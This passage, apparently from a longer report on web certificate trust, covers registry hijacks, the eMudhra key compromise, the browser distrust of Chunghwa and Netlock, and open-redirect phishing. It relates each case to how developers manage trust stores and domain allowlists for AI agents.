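The list may not show this dependence. Arntz notes that sites serving other countries also use these three endings, so a short, catchy name ending in .as may belong to a company with no connection to American Samoa. Even a .com domain may rely on a small registry if its name servers have names under that registry's ending. In 2005, Ramasubramanian and Sirer found such chains throughout the name system.

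A developer can reduce exposure by leaving out regional names that the agent doesn't need. Google.com would do for many tasks that google.com.gh serves, and it doesn't depend on Ghana's registry. For the remaining names, the developer can specify the expected certificate authority, as Firefox's updater did in 2011. In the records that The Hacker News reviewed, every other certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own authority, so software that required this issuer would have rejected the attackers' certificates for those three names. The same rule would not protect the consulate that uses Let's Encrypt, because the attacker could get a certificate there too. The developer would have to specify the consulate's key instead.

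### How rare and how short

A developer might reply that registry takeovers are too rare and too brief to plan for. There are about 250 country-code endings. Counting only Togo's in 2017 and the three in 2026 gives four takeovers in roughly nine years, so the yearly rate per ending is

4 ÷ (250 × 9) ≈ 0.18%.

At that rate, and if takeovers were independent, a list with entries under ten such endings would have about a 1.8% chance of including at least one that is taken over in a given year. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out takeovers that nobody noticed or that didn't produce certificates, as well as all attacks on single domains, such as the one on eth.limo. The rate is also an average across registries that differ widely. Attackers took over three registries within six days in 2026, which suggests a common method or a shared weakness, though Google has not explained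 how they got in.

A short hijack will probably miss a single user's agent. If the hijack lasts 90 minutes and the agent opens the page once a day at a random time, it has about a 6% chance of visiting during the hijack. But a company that runs thousands of agents will have some of them on the page at any hour. The attackers obtained most of the certificates within 90 minutes, but they may have controlled the names for longer. The full duration is unknown, though in Togo it was apparently a week.

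A certificate also outlasts the hijack used to obtain it. Once the registry's rightful operator regains control, the attacker needs another way to divert visitors, such as control of their local network or forged DNS answers like those suspected in Iran in 2011. Diverted visitors will see nothing wrong until the certificate expires or their software detects that it has been blocked or revoked.

The reply is therefore reasonable for an agent that looks up a visa fee, since a wrong figure can be corrected later. It is much weaker for an agent that logs in or uploads a passport, because a single visit during a hijack is enough to give the attacker the password or document, and restoring the domain does not undo that.

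## eMudhra, 2026: compromised certificates and outdated copies of trust stores

The registry hijackers still had to pass a certificate authority's checks. Three weeks later, browser makers learned of a fault that would have let an attacker skip those checks. In April 2025, eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had incorrectly generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates, so anyone could recover them from public data. A researcher known as Wayne reported this on 17 October 2026.

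Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*, reports that six of the eight certificates were for websites and two were for signing software. They were intermediate certificates, which can sign further certificates, so anyone who recovered the key to one of the six website certificates could make a certificate for any domain.

Wayne proved the claim by signing a short message with each of the eight keys, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. The signatures matched eMudhra's certificates, although eMudhra had not made them.

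### Two sets of keys with the same labels

eMudhra created the keys on 30 April 2025 in a key ceremony, the formal procedure by which an authority generates its keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's preliminary explanation. Some customers needed their data kept in the United States or Europe, so eMudhra planned to export the keys to data centres there, and it rehearsed the export during the ceremony. The original keys were sound. The rehearsal left a second, weak set with the same labels, and eMudhra used the weak set for its certificates. Hochstein points out that the customers' requirement and the rehearsal were both meant to make the system safer.

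Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the fault persisted through two independent audits and about 18 months of public exposure. An auditor could have found it without visiting eMudhra's premises, because the evidence was in the certificates.

The company may also have missed a warning. On 3 June 2025 Sectigo, a large certificate authority formerly called Comodo, emailed eMudhra to say that the signatures on the revocation lists of six eMudhra intermediates did not verify. eMudhra's email system quarantined the message, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the public tracker where authorities report their failures. After Sectigo raised the matter publicly, eMudhra found that it had signed the lists with the wrong key, according to a related Bugzilla record (2025).

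These six were apparently among the eight compromised intermediates, but this is an inference. The number matches the six website certificates, and two sets of keys with the same labels could easily cause such a mix-up. *eMudhra* (2026), Mozilla Bugzilla's record of the later compromise, also links to one of the 2025 reports. If the inference is right, eMudhra fixed a symptom and left the weak keys in place for another 16 months.

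### From browsers to everything else

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives the time of Wayne's report to the Chrome team as 18:05 UTC on a Saturday. In Mozilla's announcement, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson writes that Mozilla received a report two hours later and took just under three hours to protect Firefox users.

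| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | Response |
|---|---|
| 17th, 18:05 | Google receives the report and blocks the keys in Chrome the same day |
| 17th, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17th, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| 19th | Apple begins blocking them, and other trust store operators learn of the problem in confidence |
| 20th | Microsoft blocks them, Mozilla makes the incident public, and the Go programming language gets a fix |
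| 19th onwards | Linux distributions, Node.js and Python packages release updates |
| 23rd | Apple also blocks the eMudhra root above the intermediates |

The dates for the last group are release dates. Somebody still had to install each update on each machine.

### Revocation and blocking lists

A certificate authority publishes a signed list of revoked serial numbers, or answers queries about single certificates, as DigiNotar's service did. eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates within 14 hours of confirming the fault. Jackson advised that software needed no further fix if it reliably checked for revocation and refused to connect when it could not get an answer. Much software never checks, and many programs that do will connect anyway if they get no answer.

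Browser makers therefore compile their own lists of revoked certificates to block and send them to every copy of the browser. Mozilla has done this since 2015 with OneCRL, and Google does it with CRLSets. New entries take effect without a browser update or a restart. Because the browser has the list before it connects, an attacker cannot hide a revocation by blocking a query.

Google's entries block the eight keys, so Chrome rejects every certificate that contains one of them, whoever issued it. This mattered because at least one other authority besides eMudhra had issued certificates for these keys.

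### Sectigo's signature on eMudhra's keys

A newer authority's root may be missing from older phones and computers. An established authority can help by cross-signing, which means issuing another certificate for the newer authority's key under its own, more widely accepted root. eMudhra sent the weak keys to Sectigo, which cross-signed them. According to a notice quoted in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026), Apple blocked 12 certificates, four of which were presumably Sectigo's versions.

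Suppose an agent's software connects to consulate.example and receives a forged certificate. It can reach an accepted root in three steps:

1. A compromised eMudhra key signed the certificate for consulate.example.
2. Sectigo signed a certificate for that eMudhra key.
3. The software's trust store contains Sectigo's root.

This is a simple case of transitive trust. The developer relies on Sectigo, which relied on eMudhra to generate its keys properly, so the developer relies on eMudhra too. A developer who had deleted eMudhra's root would still have accepted the forgery, just as Entrust's signature could lead a browser to trust DigiNotar again.

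Sectigo could have checked that eMudhra held the private keys, since an applicant normally proves this by signing the request. eMudhra did hold them, but that check cannot rule out that someone else holds them too.

Cross-signing also complicates the repair, because some software can remove roots but can't block an intermediate. Removing only eMudhra's root leaves the path through Sectigo open, while also removing the Sectigo root makes the software reject legitimate websites that depend on it. Jackson therefore recommended blocking the listed intermediates, and considering the removal of roots only where software couldn't do that.

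### Copies of Mozilla's list

Few programs other than browsers are backed by a root program. Many copy Mozilla's trust store, which Mozilla publishes with the NSS security library. Linux distributions repackage it, many Python programs get it from the certifi package, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a copy built in. These copies contain roots but not the OneCRL entries listing the intermediates that Firefox should reject.

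Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the published list on 20 October to protect the users of these copies, although Firefox did not need the change. Jackson warned that other software would lose access to some servers until the servers' operators obtained new certificates.

A correction takes effect at a company only after Mozilla changes its list, the maintainers of certifi publish a new version, a developer rebuilds a program with it, and the company replaces the copies it is running. The company may not know that it has any. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where their trust stores are.

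The makers of Go instead gave Go's certificate library a deny list of the eight keys, according to Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026). This also closes the path through Sectigo. But a Go program normally contains its own copy of the library, so its developer has to rebuild the program with the new version.

Even programs on the same computer can trust different certificates. From 19 October, Apple's block protected software that used the Mac's normal certificate check. But Apple warned that several command-line tools, including curl, git and python3, used a separate file of roots. For certificates leading to a root in that file, these tools checked neither Apple's block nor revocation data. Apple promised to correct the file in a later macOS update. Users could remove the roots by hand in the meantime, but another update might put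 them back.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, predicted "a very, very long tail" of forgotten Linux machines, household devices and old tools with their own copies of the roots. The original intermediates do not expire until April 2040, so software that ignores revocation and never gets an update could accept forgeries until then.

### Why browsers were safe before anyone knew

A blocking list helps only after somebody reports a problem. For the previous 18 months, browser users had depended on Certificate Transparency, the public logging of certificates. According to the website about the incident, the logs had no entries for these intermediates during that period. Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari require proof of logging, so they would have rejected a forged certificate even before anybody knew of the fault.

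Most command-line tools and libraries have no such requirement. One difficulty is that the program needs a current list of approved logs. Logs open and close, so a tool that nobody has updated for three years might start rejecting good websites. A browser maker can send out new lists continually, but the volunteers behind a small library usually have no way to send them to the programs that contain it. They have trouble delivering revocation data for the same reason.

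Nobody can rule out earlier attacks on these programs. eMudhra's chairman said the incident had caused no compromises or data breaches. The company can examine its own systems, but an attacker who recovered a key from public data would not have needed to break into them. A forged certificate used only against command-line tools would have left no trace in eMudhra's records or in the public logs, whereas DigiNotar's investigators had damaged server records to work from.

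Cloudflare's *Tracking exploitation and patching of eMudhra's weak keys* (2026) describes evidence of attempted exploitation after the announcement. A summary of its findings, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), reports about 22,000 connection attempts involving the keys in a week. In about 160 of them, the certificate did not match the name requested. These figures count connections, not attackers or victims, and many may have come from people testing their own systems.

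According to the same summary, someone forged a certificate less than an hour after Mozilla's announcement, while several Linux distributions were still preparing updates. Delaying the announcement would have given them more time, but it would have left system administrators unaware of keys that others might already have found.

### eMudhra's standing

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. That business brought in only 1% of the company's revenue, according to Greig, and the company's chairman blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reported the start of an outside review. India's IT ministry said it was investigating, but also accused some social media accounts of fear-mongering.

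In early November, the Chrome Root Program stated in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would reject certificates under the company's remaining root if they were first logged after 16 November. The same month, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more eMudhra authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

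These measures also affected websites that were not at fault. Mozilla's incident record, still open on 10 November, links to complaints that two Indian government websites would not load. eMudhra had said that, as far as it knew, the eight intermediates had issued no publicly trusted website certificates. The two sites therefore probably had sound certificates and failed to load because browsers no longer accepted the root above them.

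### Agents that fetch pages without a browser

Public information about the incident concerns browsers, operating systems and programming tools, so the implications for an AI agent have to be inferred from the software the agent uses to fetch pages.

| How the agent fetches pages | Roots it normally relies on | What blocks a forged eMudhra certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Current Chrome or Firefox | The browser's | Certificate Transparency and a blocking list |
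| Python program using certifi | A copy of Mozilla's | A new version of certifi, once installed |
| Node.js program | A copy built into Node.js | A new version of Node.js, once installed |
| Go program | Usually the operating system's | A deny list, once the developer rebuilds the program |
| curl or git on a Mac | A file supplied with macOS | A corrected file |

A coding agent may use several of these in one task. It might read documentation in Chrome, download a file with curl and then run a Python script that contacts another server. Curl and the script could still accept a forged certificate that Chrome rejected, even if the domain was on the agent's allowlist.

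The attacker still has to divert the agent's connection, which is easier when the agent runs on a laptop using hotel Wi-Fi than when it runs in a large data centre. If the agent downloads and runs software, the attacker could then take over the agent's machine.

A developer can check whether an agent is exposed by using the test addresses on the website about the incident, which a safe client should refuse to open. The test has to run through the agent's own fetching tool, in the container or on the server where the tool normally runs, because opening an address in the developer's browser tests only that browser. If another company runs the fetching tool, its customers may have to ask which trust store the tool uses and how quickly the company installs updates.

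Specifying which certificate authority to expect for an important site would have worked better here than in the registry hijacks. An agent set to accept only Let's Encrypt certificates from consulate.example would have rejected one signed with eMudhra's key. A CAA record would not have helped, because a forger can ignore it.

An agent with a short allowlist can also manage with a smaller trust store. On the invented figures from the DigiNotar case, with a yearly risk of 0.1% for each of 100 authorities, keeping only the five that the listed sites use would lower the total from about 9.5% to

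1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The agent would lose access to a listed site if it moved to a sixth authority, so somebody would have to maintain the smaller store. The estimate is also too low if any of the five has cross-signed for other authorities. A developer who kept the Sectigo root involved in this case would still have accepted eMudhra's compromised keys.

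## Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025: how browsers withdraw trust

Google blocked eMudhra's weak keys on the day it heard about them, but browser makers move more slowly when an authority's keys are sound and its conduct is poor. On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated breaches of the rules, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after publicly reported incidents. Google did not allege that anyone had broken into either company or stolen a key.

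Google requires an authority's root to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and it judged both companies by that standard. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), value depends mainly on how the authority is used, for example whether it is issuing website certificates and whether Chrome relies on them. Google publishes no formula for risk. Any accepted authority can issue certificates for any domain, so a small one can do as much harm as a large one, though far fewer sites need it. The standard will therefore be harder for small authorities to meet.

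### Missed deadlines in Taiwan and Hungary

Google's announcement did not list the breaches. The fullest record of Chunghwa's breaches is *調查報告* (2026), an investigation report by the Control Yuan, the body that oversees Taiwan's government. The report concerns a certificate authority for government websites, which Chunghwa ran for the Ministry of Digital Affairs under one of its own commercial roots. It lists eight breaches between March 2024 and March 2025.

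The first came to light on 19 March 2024, when Chrome's team reported three faulty certificates. In *Chunghwa Telecom*, tmkuo (2024), writing for the government authority, reported that about 6,450 certificates had the same fault. Each marked a field that lists its permitted uses as "critical", which industry rules had forbidden since September 2023. Staff had corrected the setting on 11 March but had left the older certificates in use.

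Under the rules, an authority must revoke certificates with errors of this kind within five days, or within 24 hours after a security failure. Chunghwa took 55 days. In May 2024 it found an error in another field of 12,911 certificates and took 36 days to revoke them.

In the discussion below tmkuo's report, the government authority argued that the first error did not affect anyone's security, that officials at several levels had to approve each replacement, and that meeting the deadline might do more harm than missing it. This argument is reasonable for those 6,450 certificates, but an authority that needs eight weeks to replace them after a harmless error would probably not manage it in a day if keys were stolen. A rehearsal can test the same ability without breaking any websites, and Chunghwa held one in November 2025.

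Another breach concerned security more directly. In March 2025 Google told Chunghwa that the government authority had not fully checked CAA records, which limit who may issue certificates for a domain. As a result, the authority had issued certificates in error. The ministry fined Chunghwa NT$500,000.

Among other problems, Netlock failed to declare its own intermediates on time. Browser makers share a register of authorities, the Common CA Database, and an authority must enter each new intermediate there within a week. In June 2024, Netlock's representative nagy.nikolett admitted in *NETLOCK*, an entry on Mozilla's public incident tracker, that it had missed that deadline for one intermediate. An outsider found three more undeclared ones. Netlock then announced that it had registered all four, but it had entered four different certificates with the same names and keys. It registered the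 right ones on 18 July and promised to train its staff. Chrome's team called Netlock's handling of incidents a "concerning pattern" and noted that the team had raised similar concerns roughly 13 months earlier.

These were clerical errors, but an unregistered intermediate can sign certificates for any domain, and browser makers cannot supervise one they don't know about.

### A cut-off date for new certificates

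Chrome did not reject every certificate from the two companies. Its rule works as follows:

1. Chrome follows the signatures on a website's certificate up to a root.
2. If the root belongs to Chunghwa or Netlock, Chrome looks for the certificate's earliest timestamp from the Certificate Transparency logs.
3. If that timestamp is from 31 July 2025 or earlier, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires.
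4. If it is later, Chrome shows a full-page warning.

Google chose this method to limit disruption for existing customers. It was also suitable because the concern was how Chunghwa and Netlock would behave in future, and their existing certificates depended less on that. Browsers had to reject DigiNotar's old certificates because nobody could tell which were genuine, but nobody had given a similar reason to doubt Chunghwa's or Netlock's. Websites had two months' notice and could then keep their current certificates until they expired, which for Chunghwa's customers meant up to a year.

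The timestamp matters because an authority sets a certificate's issue date itself and could falsify it, but it cannot backdate a log's timestamp. Mozilla's equivalent rule for Firefox uses the certificate's date, so it depends more on the authority's honesty, although the logs could expose a large discrepancy.

The authorities also had to keep following the rules during their removal. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that further failures could bring faster removal or extra restrictions, such as limits on the names an authority may certify. Such a limit would suit an authority that serves only Taiwanese government websites. If browsers accepted its certificates only for names ending in gov.tw, they would reject any certificate it wrongly issued for Google.

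Mozilla set a different date for Firefox to stop trusting Chunghwa's oldest root, and for a different reason. Under its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, and Chunghwa's was due to lose that trust on 15 April 2025. Taiwan's ministry asked for more time because it was arranging about 12,000 replacement certificates for government sites. Wilson (2025) at first proposed a delay of two or three months in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*. Jing (2025) reported in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs* that Mozilla eventually kept the root but rejected certificates issued after 15 April. A certificate issued under that root in June 2025 would therefore work in Chrome but not in Firefox. Chunghwa said Edge and Safari still accepted its certificates.

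Agents that fetch pages without a browser may apply neither date. A plain file of root certificates has no field for a cut-off date, and a program that ignores log timestamps cannot enforce Chrome's rule. In the discussion Wilson began, one participant warned that cut-off dates caused trouble for tools such as curl, which copy the browser makers' lists. Another replied that developers had fixed the bug in curl and similar ones in Go and certifi. A Sectigo employee argued that anyone who copies Mozilla's list should also follow the conditions Mozilla attaches to it.

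### Getting into Chrome's trust store

Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) sets out the steps for an authority that wants its root in Chrome:

1. The authority enters its root, audit reports and policies in the Common CA Database and submits a request.
2. Chrome's team checks that the application is complete and meets the minimum requirements.
3. A period of public discussion follows.
4. Chrome's team reviews the application in detail, including what came up in the discussion.
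5. Google decides and informs the authority. It adds accepted roots to Chrome roughly once a quarter.

The applicant's root key must be less than five years old, and an auditor must have attested to how the authority generated it. The authority must also have undergone at least one complete audit. Mozilla estimates that getting a new root into the major trust stores typically takes two to three years.

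Once accepted, the authority needs a full audit at least once a year, with no gaps in coverage. But audits have a poor record of giving early warning. The Control Yuan found that the October 2023 audit of Chunghwa's government authority raised no concern about compliance. The next audit, in October 2024, reported the late revocations, but only months after they had drawn angry comments on Mozilla's tracker. DigiNotar and eMudhra were also audited. The ministry told investigators that browser makers now check certificates continuously with automated tools, which an annual audit cannot match. Mozilla has tried to make audits more useful. According to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), its rules since July 2026 concentrate on whether auditors and outsiders can understand how an authority's systems work.

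Public incident reports fill some of the gap. Authorities in Chrome's store must report every breach, however minor, on Mozilla's tracker and answer questions there. Anyone may also open a report against an authority, under the rules in Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*. Even well-run authorities appear on the tracker. For example, Let's Encrypt's representative aaron (2026) reported that the authority's policy document lacked a newly required statement that it followed Chrome's rules. Chrome's team pays more attention to how an authority responds than to the number of reports, because an authority that hid its mistakes would have a clean record.

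Google has also tried to control how trust passes from one company to another. An authority in its store "MUST NOT assume trust is transferable" and must give at least 30 days' notice of a sale, where the law allows. It needs Google's approval before issuing an intermediate certificate that an outside company will operate. These rules let Google see where trust is being passed on, though approval alone would not reveal a badly generated key like eMudhra's.

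### Roots with a single purpose

The current policy also requires each root in Chrome's store to serve only websites. Some older roots sign certificates for email, smartcards or electronic timestamps as well. When such a root causes a problem on the web, its owner is reluctant to act because the remedy would interrupt those services.

Firmaprofesional, a Spanish certificate authority, shows the difficulty. The rule applied to existing roots from 15 June 2026, and on 10 July Google told the company that its root did not comply. In *Firmaprofesional*, the company's representative, clopez (2026), identified seven intermediates that broke the rule, none of which had issued a website certificate. The company had twice confirmed that it understood the policy and intended to comply, but had not replied to two drafts or a request for a progress report. Google set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional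 accepted the date, moved its website customers to DigiCert, a much larger authority, and said it would ask browser makers to remove the root.

It did not revoke the seven intermediates, because that would have interrupted services outside the web. A critic on the tracker objected that phasing out a root penalizes the authority for a breach but does not excuse it from repairing the breach. Otherwise, the critic argued, an authority could ignore a rule and wait for its root to be phased out. The objection is sound on deterrence, but the practical danger was smaller than it suggests, since Chrome would soon stop accepting new certificates under the root.

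### Symantec and Entrust

Removing trust gradually had worked on much larger companies. Chrome withdrew trust from Symantec in stages in 2017 and 2018, after the company wrongly issued certificates on a large scale. *Google cuts trust in Chunghwa Telecom's certificates* (Jing and Li, 2025) reports that Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Entrust, which had once cross-signed for DigiNotar, lost Chrome's trust in 2024. Google cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chrome Update Will Block Entrust Certificates by November 2024*, 2024). Chrome began rejecting Entrust's new certificates on 12 November, after Google delayed the change by 11 days to fit a major browser release (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). By April 2026 Sectigo held two of Entrust's roots, and Wilson (2026) announces in *Upcoming April 2026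 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* that they will no longer be trusted for websites.

### Fina and the stores that never accepted it

A root program protects its users most easily by not admitting careless authorities. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's lookup service, 1.1.1.1, between February 2024 and August 2025. Microsoft's trust store and an EU trust list accepted Fina. The stores of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not, so their users were safe unless somebody had added Fina's root manually.

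Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. Most of the other names on the certificates were not registered domains, which suggested to Cloudflare that Fina had not checked who controlled them. Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issue, but others stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

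Cloudflare admitted that it should have noticed much earlier. Its service for warning customers about unexpected certificates did not cover certificates for IP addresses. The service also produced too many alerts to review by hand, so Cloudflare had not switched it on for all its own domains. Staff then misjudged the first two outside reports and reacted only when a third appeared on a public mailing list.

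Discovery also depended on luck, because Fina had put the certificates in the public logs even though most name lookup programs would have accepted them without proof of logging. An agent that used Microsoft's trust store could have accepted Fina's certificates while Chrome on the same computer rejected them.

### Who decides, and who pays

A few companies make these decisions, and Google has the most influence. Jing and Li cite an estimate that Chrome had over 66% of the world's browser market in 2025. Google reserves "sole discretion" over its store and accepts no duty to justify its decisions.

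In practice, Google consults and explains more than it has to. It sent a draft of an earlier version of its policy to the certificate authorities in its store, and 19 returned 98 comments. Eight sent 21 more after a second draft, according to Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025). Google changed the text both times. An industry forum sets the basic rules for issuing certificates, and Google cannot grant exceptions to them by itself. However, the consultation on the drafts did not include the Taiwanese agencies that had to replace their certificates.

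Public scrutiny also depends on people being free to criticise. In another tracker entry, Sectigo's *DigiCert*, a Sectigo representative describes a letter in which DigiCert's lawyers threatened legal action over a Sectigo executive's comments on the tracker. Sectigo replied that the comments were questions and opinions. The companies are competitors, so each had commercial reasons for its position, but an outside volunteer would find such a letter harder to ignore.

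Website owners bear much of the burden of removal. The government authority had 11,409 valid certificates on 1 May 2025. The Control Yuan says all of them were due to fail on 1 August, but Chrome's notice exempted those logged by the end of July. The ministry still paid another Taiwanese authority NT$83 million for two years of certificates, though it maintained that it had already planned to use a second supplier. Each agency had to switch certificates by hand. The Control Yuan found no damage, but judged the administrative cost hard to estimate. Jing and Li also report a worry that users who see warnings on legitimate sites will learn to ignore them.

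Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post defending Google's decision, replies that authorities agreed to the requirements when they joined, and that excusing one would lower the standard for all. This is a stronger answer to the authorities than to their customers, who did not agree to them. The better answer to customers is the gradual cut-off, together with a rule that authorities must support automatic issue and renewal for every type of website certificate by March 2027. A site that renews automatically can change authorities with far less work.

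Critics also suspect that the largest authorities are safe from removal. In May 2025 Microsoft's representative u654666 reported in *Microsoft PKI Services* that there were about 75 million valid certificates Microsoft had not revoked within five days. That is almost 3,900 times as many as in Chunghwa's two batches combined. The cause was a trivial error in a policy document, which said the certificates lacked a setting they had always had. One commenter compared revoking them to recalling washing machines because of a misprint in the manual. Microsoft said that revoking them all at once would create revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which some software could not process. It planned to revoke them in weekly batches until November, by which time many would have expired.

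The episode shows that an authority's size can make a rule impossible to follow on time. It does not prove a double standard, because Google acted against Chunghwa over repeated failures, not one late revocation. The Symantec and Entrust cases are evidence that browser makers can remove a large authority if they allow enough time. But removals also help create large authorities. Symantec's business and Firmaprofesional's website customers both went to DigiCert. Having fewer authorities reduces the chances that one will fail, but makes each remaining one harder to remove.

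Removal need not be permanent. Chunghwa applied to Mozilla with a new root in December 2025 (realsky, *Add Chunghwa Telecom CHT TrustRoot CA*). It also applied to return to Chrome (Jing and Chan, *Chunghwa Telecom upgrades certificate governance, applies for Chrome root trust list*). Netlock's disclosure habits had apparently changed less. NETLOCK (2026) admitted that it had again known about an incident for almost 14 days that summer before disclosing it.

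### Running an agent's allowlist like a trust store

Like a root program, a developer who keeps a list of approved domains for an agent has to add entries, review them and decide when to remove them. The main difference is that an authority applies to join a trust store and accepts its rules, whereas a developer can add a domain without telling its operator.

| | Chrome's trust store | A developer's domain allowlist |
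|---|---|---|
| Who proposes an entry | The authority | The developer, or a customer who needs the site |
| Who reviews it | Chrome's team, auditors and the public | Whoever the developer assigns |
| Who must report failures | The authority, in public | Nobody, unless the operator has agreed to |
| What leads to removal | Breaches, poor responses, old keys or mixed purposes | Whatever the developer has decided to watch for |

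The operator of consulate.example may open its pages to visitors' comments, add a redirect or let the domain's registration lapse. It has no duty to warn a developer it has never heard of, so the developer has to check for such changes. If nobody checks, more and more domains on the list will no longer deserve trust.

Chrome's own agent avoids some of this work. In the design Parker described, a program selects the permitted sites anew for each task, so entries don't become outdated. The quality of the list then depends on how well the program chooses.

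A full root program would cost too much for most lists. Shi and colleagues counted more than 34,000 third-party endpoints in a single store of tools for agents. If each took one hour a year to review, and a reviewer worked 1,700 hours a year, the work would occupy

34,000 ÷ 1,700 = 20 people.

Mozilla, by comparison, had to write to only 54 authorities after the DigiNotar breach.

Some of the root programs' methods take little effort to adopt, though. A developer can record who added each domain and for what task, and let the entry expire unless somebody renews it. Google's test of value against risk also works for a single entry. An agent that answers visa questions needs the consulate's site every day, while a domain that it used once last year adds risk for almost no benefit. By analogy with the rule about single-purpose roots, a developer could approve a domain separately for reading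 and for sending, and then withdraw one permission without the other.

A cut-off date is harder for agent developers to copy. Chrome can keep accepting Chunghwa's older certificates because independent logs record when each one appeared. An ordinary web page has no such proof of age, and its operator can change it at any time. A developer who loses confidence in a site can't safely let the agent keep reading the site's supposedly old pages, but can stop the agent from sending the site anything while looking for a replacement.

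## Open redirects in phishing and in website script allowlists

With an open redirect, the genuine site sends the visitor to an impostor, whereas in the certificate cases the impostor could appear under a trusted name.

Suppose example.com has a forwarding page, and links to that page end with the address the visitor should go to next. An attacker writes a link that begins with example.com and ends with an address on the attacker's own domain. When someone opens it:

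1. The browser looks up example.com, checks its certificate and requests the forwarding page.
2. The server at example.com reads the second address from the link and tells the browser to go there.
3. The browser looks up the attacker's domain, checks that domain's certificate and loads the page.

Both certificates are valid, and the attacker has not broken into example.com. A program that compares only the start of the link with its allowlist approves the visit before step 1 and never checks the domain in step 3.

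Websites have good reasons to forward visitors. A login page returns people to the page they came from, and a site that has moved sends them from its old addresses to the new ones. Companies also route links in marketing emails through their own domains to count clicks, according to Microsoft's *Widespread credential phishing campaign abuses open redirector links* (2021). *Phishers Bounce Lures Off Unprotected Snapchat, Amex Sites*, a report from the email security company INKY, lists advertising as the main reason redirects will stay.

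Many of these sites could limit where they forward people. MITRE's *CWE-601*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests a list of approved destinations or a warning page that visitors must click through. A search engine would struggle to keep such a list because it links to the whole web. MITRE accepts that some sites redirect to arbitrary addresses on purpose.

Attackers can also chain redirects. One link in INKY's report led from Snapchat to Google and then to the phishing site, so a reader who spotted the redirect might have thought Google was the destination. The only way to find the final domain is to follow the whole chain, and any server in it may send the next visitor somewhere else.

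### Phishing under well-known names

The campaign that Microsoft described in 2021 used at least 350 phishing domains. The emails imitated notices from office software, and their links began with a legitimate company's domain but led to a fake sign-in page. Office workers often learn to hover over a link to check where it goes, but here they would have seen a domain they trusted. Mail filters that checked only the main domain could also let these links through.

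Over two days in the summer of 2022, INKY detected 2,029 phishing emails that used a redirect on American Express's website, or roughly 1,000 a day. The company then fixed the fault, and the links led to an error page. Over two and a half months that summer, INKY detected 6,812 emails that used a redirect on Snapchat's website, or roughly 90 a day. TechSpot reported that the American Express attacks had affected over 2,000 users, but INKY had counted emails, and nobody knows how many recipients entered a password.

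Snapchat received a report of its open redirect in August 2021 but had still not fixed it when INKY published its findings. INKY suggests that operators neglect open redirects because attackers can't use them to damage the site or steal its data, so the operator risks only its reputation while other people lose their passwords. A developer who puts a domain on an agent's allowlist therefore relies on its operator to fix a flaw that does the operator little harm.

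A larger campaign followed on 14 and 15 June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), it targeted more than 107,000 users in nearly 19,000 organisations, with links that began with Microsoft's sign-in domain. The attacker had registered the destination with Microsoft's sign-in service beforehand, so this was not a classic open redirect. The service forwarded people to a public file host run by ClickUp, a maker of project management software, where the attacker had stored malware. Even a filter that checked both domains might have let the link through, since many businesses use ClickUp.

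In *How often are redirects used in phishing in 2026?*, Kopriva (2026) examined slightly more than 350 phishing emails from the first quarter of 2026 and found redirects in just over 21%. The monthly share fell from 32% in January to 16.5% in March. Kopriva warns that the sample is far from representative, since it came from his own filters and from messages sent to the security group he writes for. The sample also includes link shorteners and partly open redirects.

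### How serious is an open redirect?

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks to web applications, included redirects in the 2013 edition. In *Top 10 2013-A10-Unvalidated Redirects and Forwards* (2013), OWASP rated their impact as moderate and called them "a favorite target of phishers". It dropped the category in 2017, explaining in *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* (2017) that the data no longer justified a place and that redirects had not ranked in a survey of the security community. SecurityWeek reported that they affected only around 8% of applications. OWASP had therefore judged the flaw too uncommon for the list, without judging it harmless.

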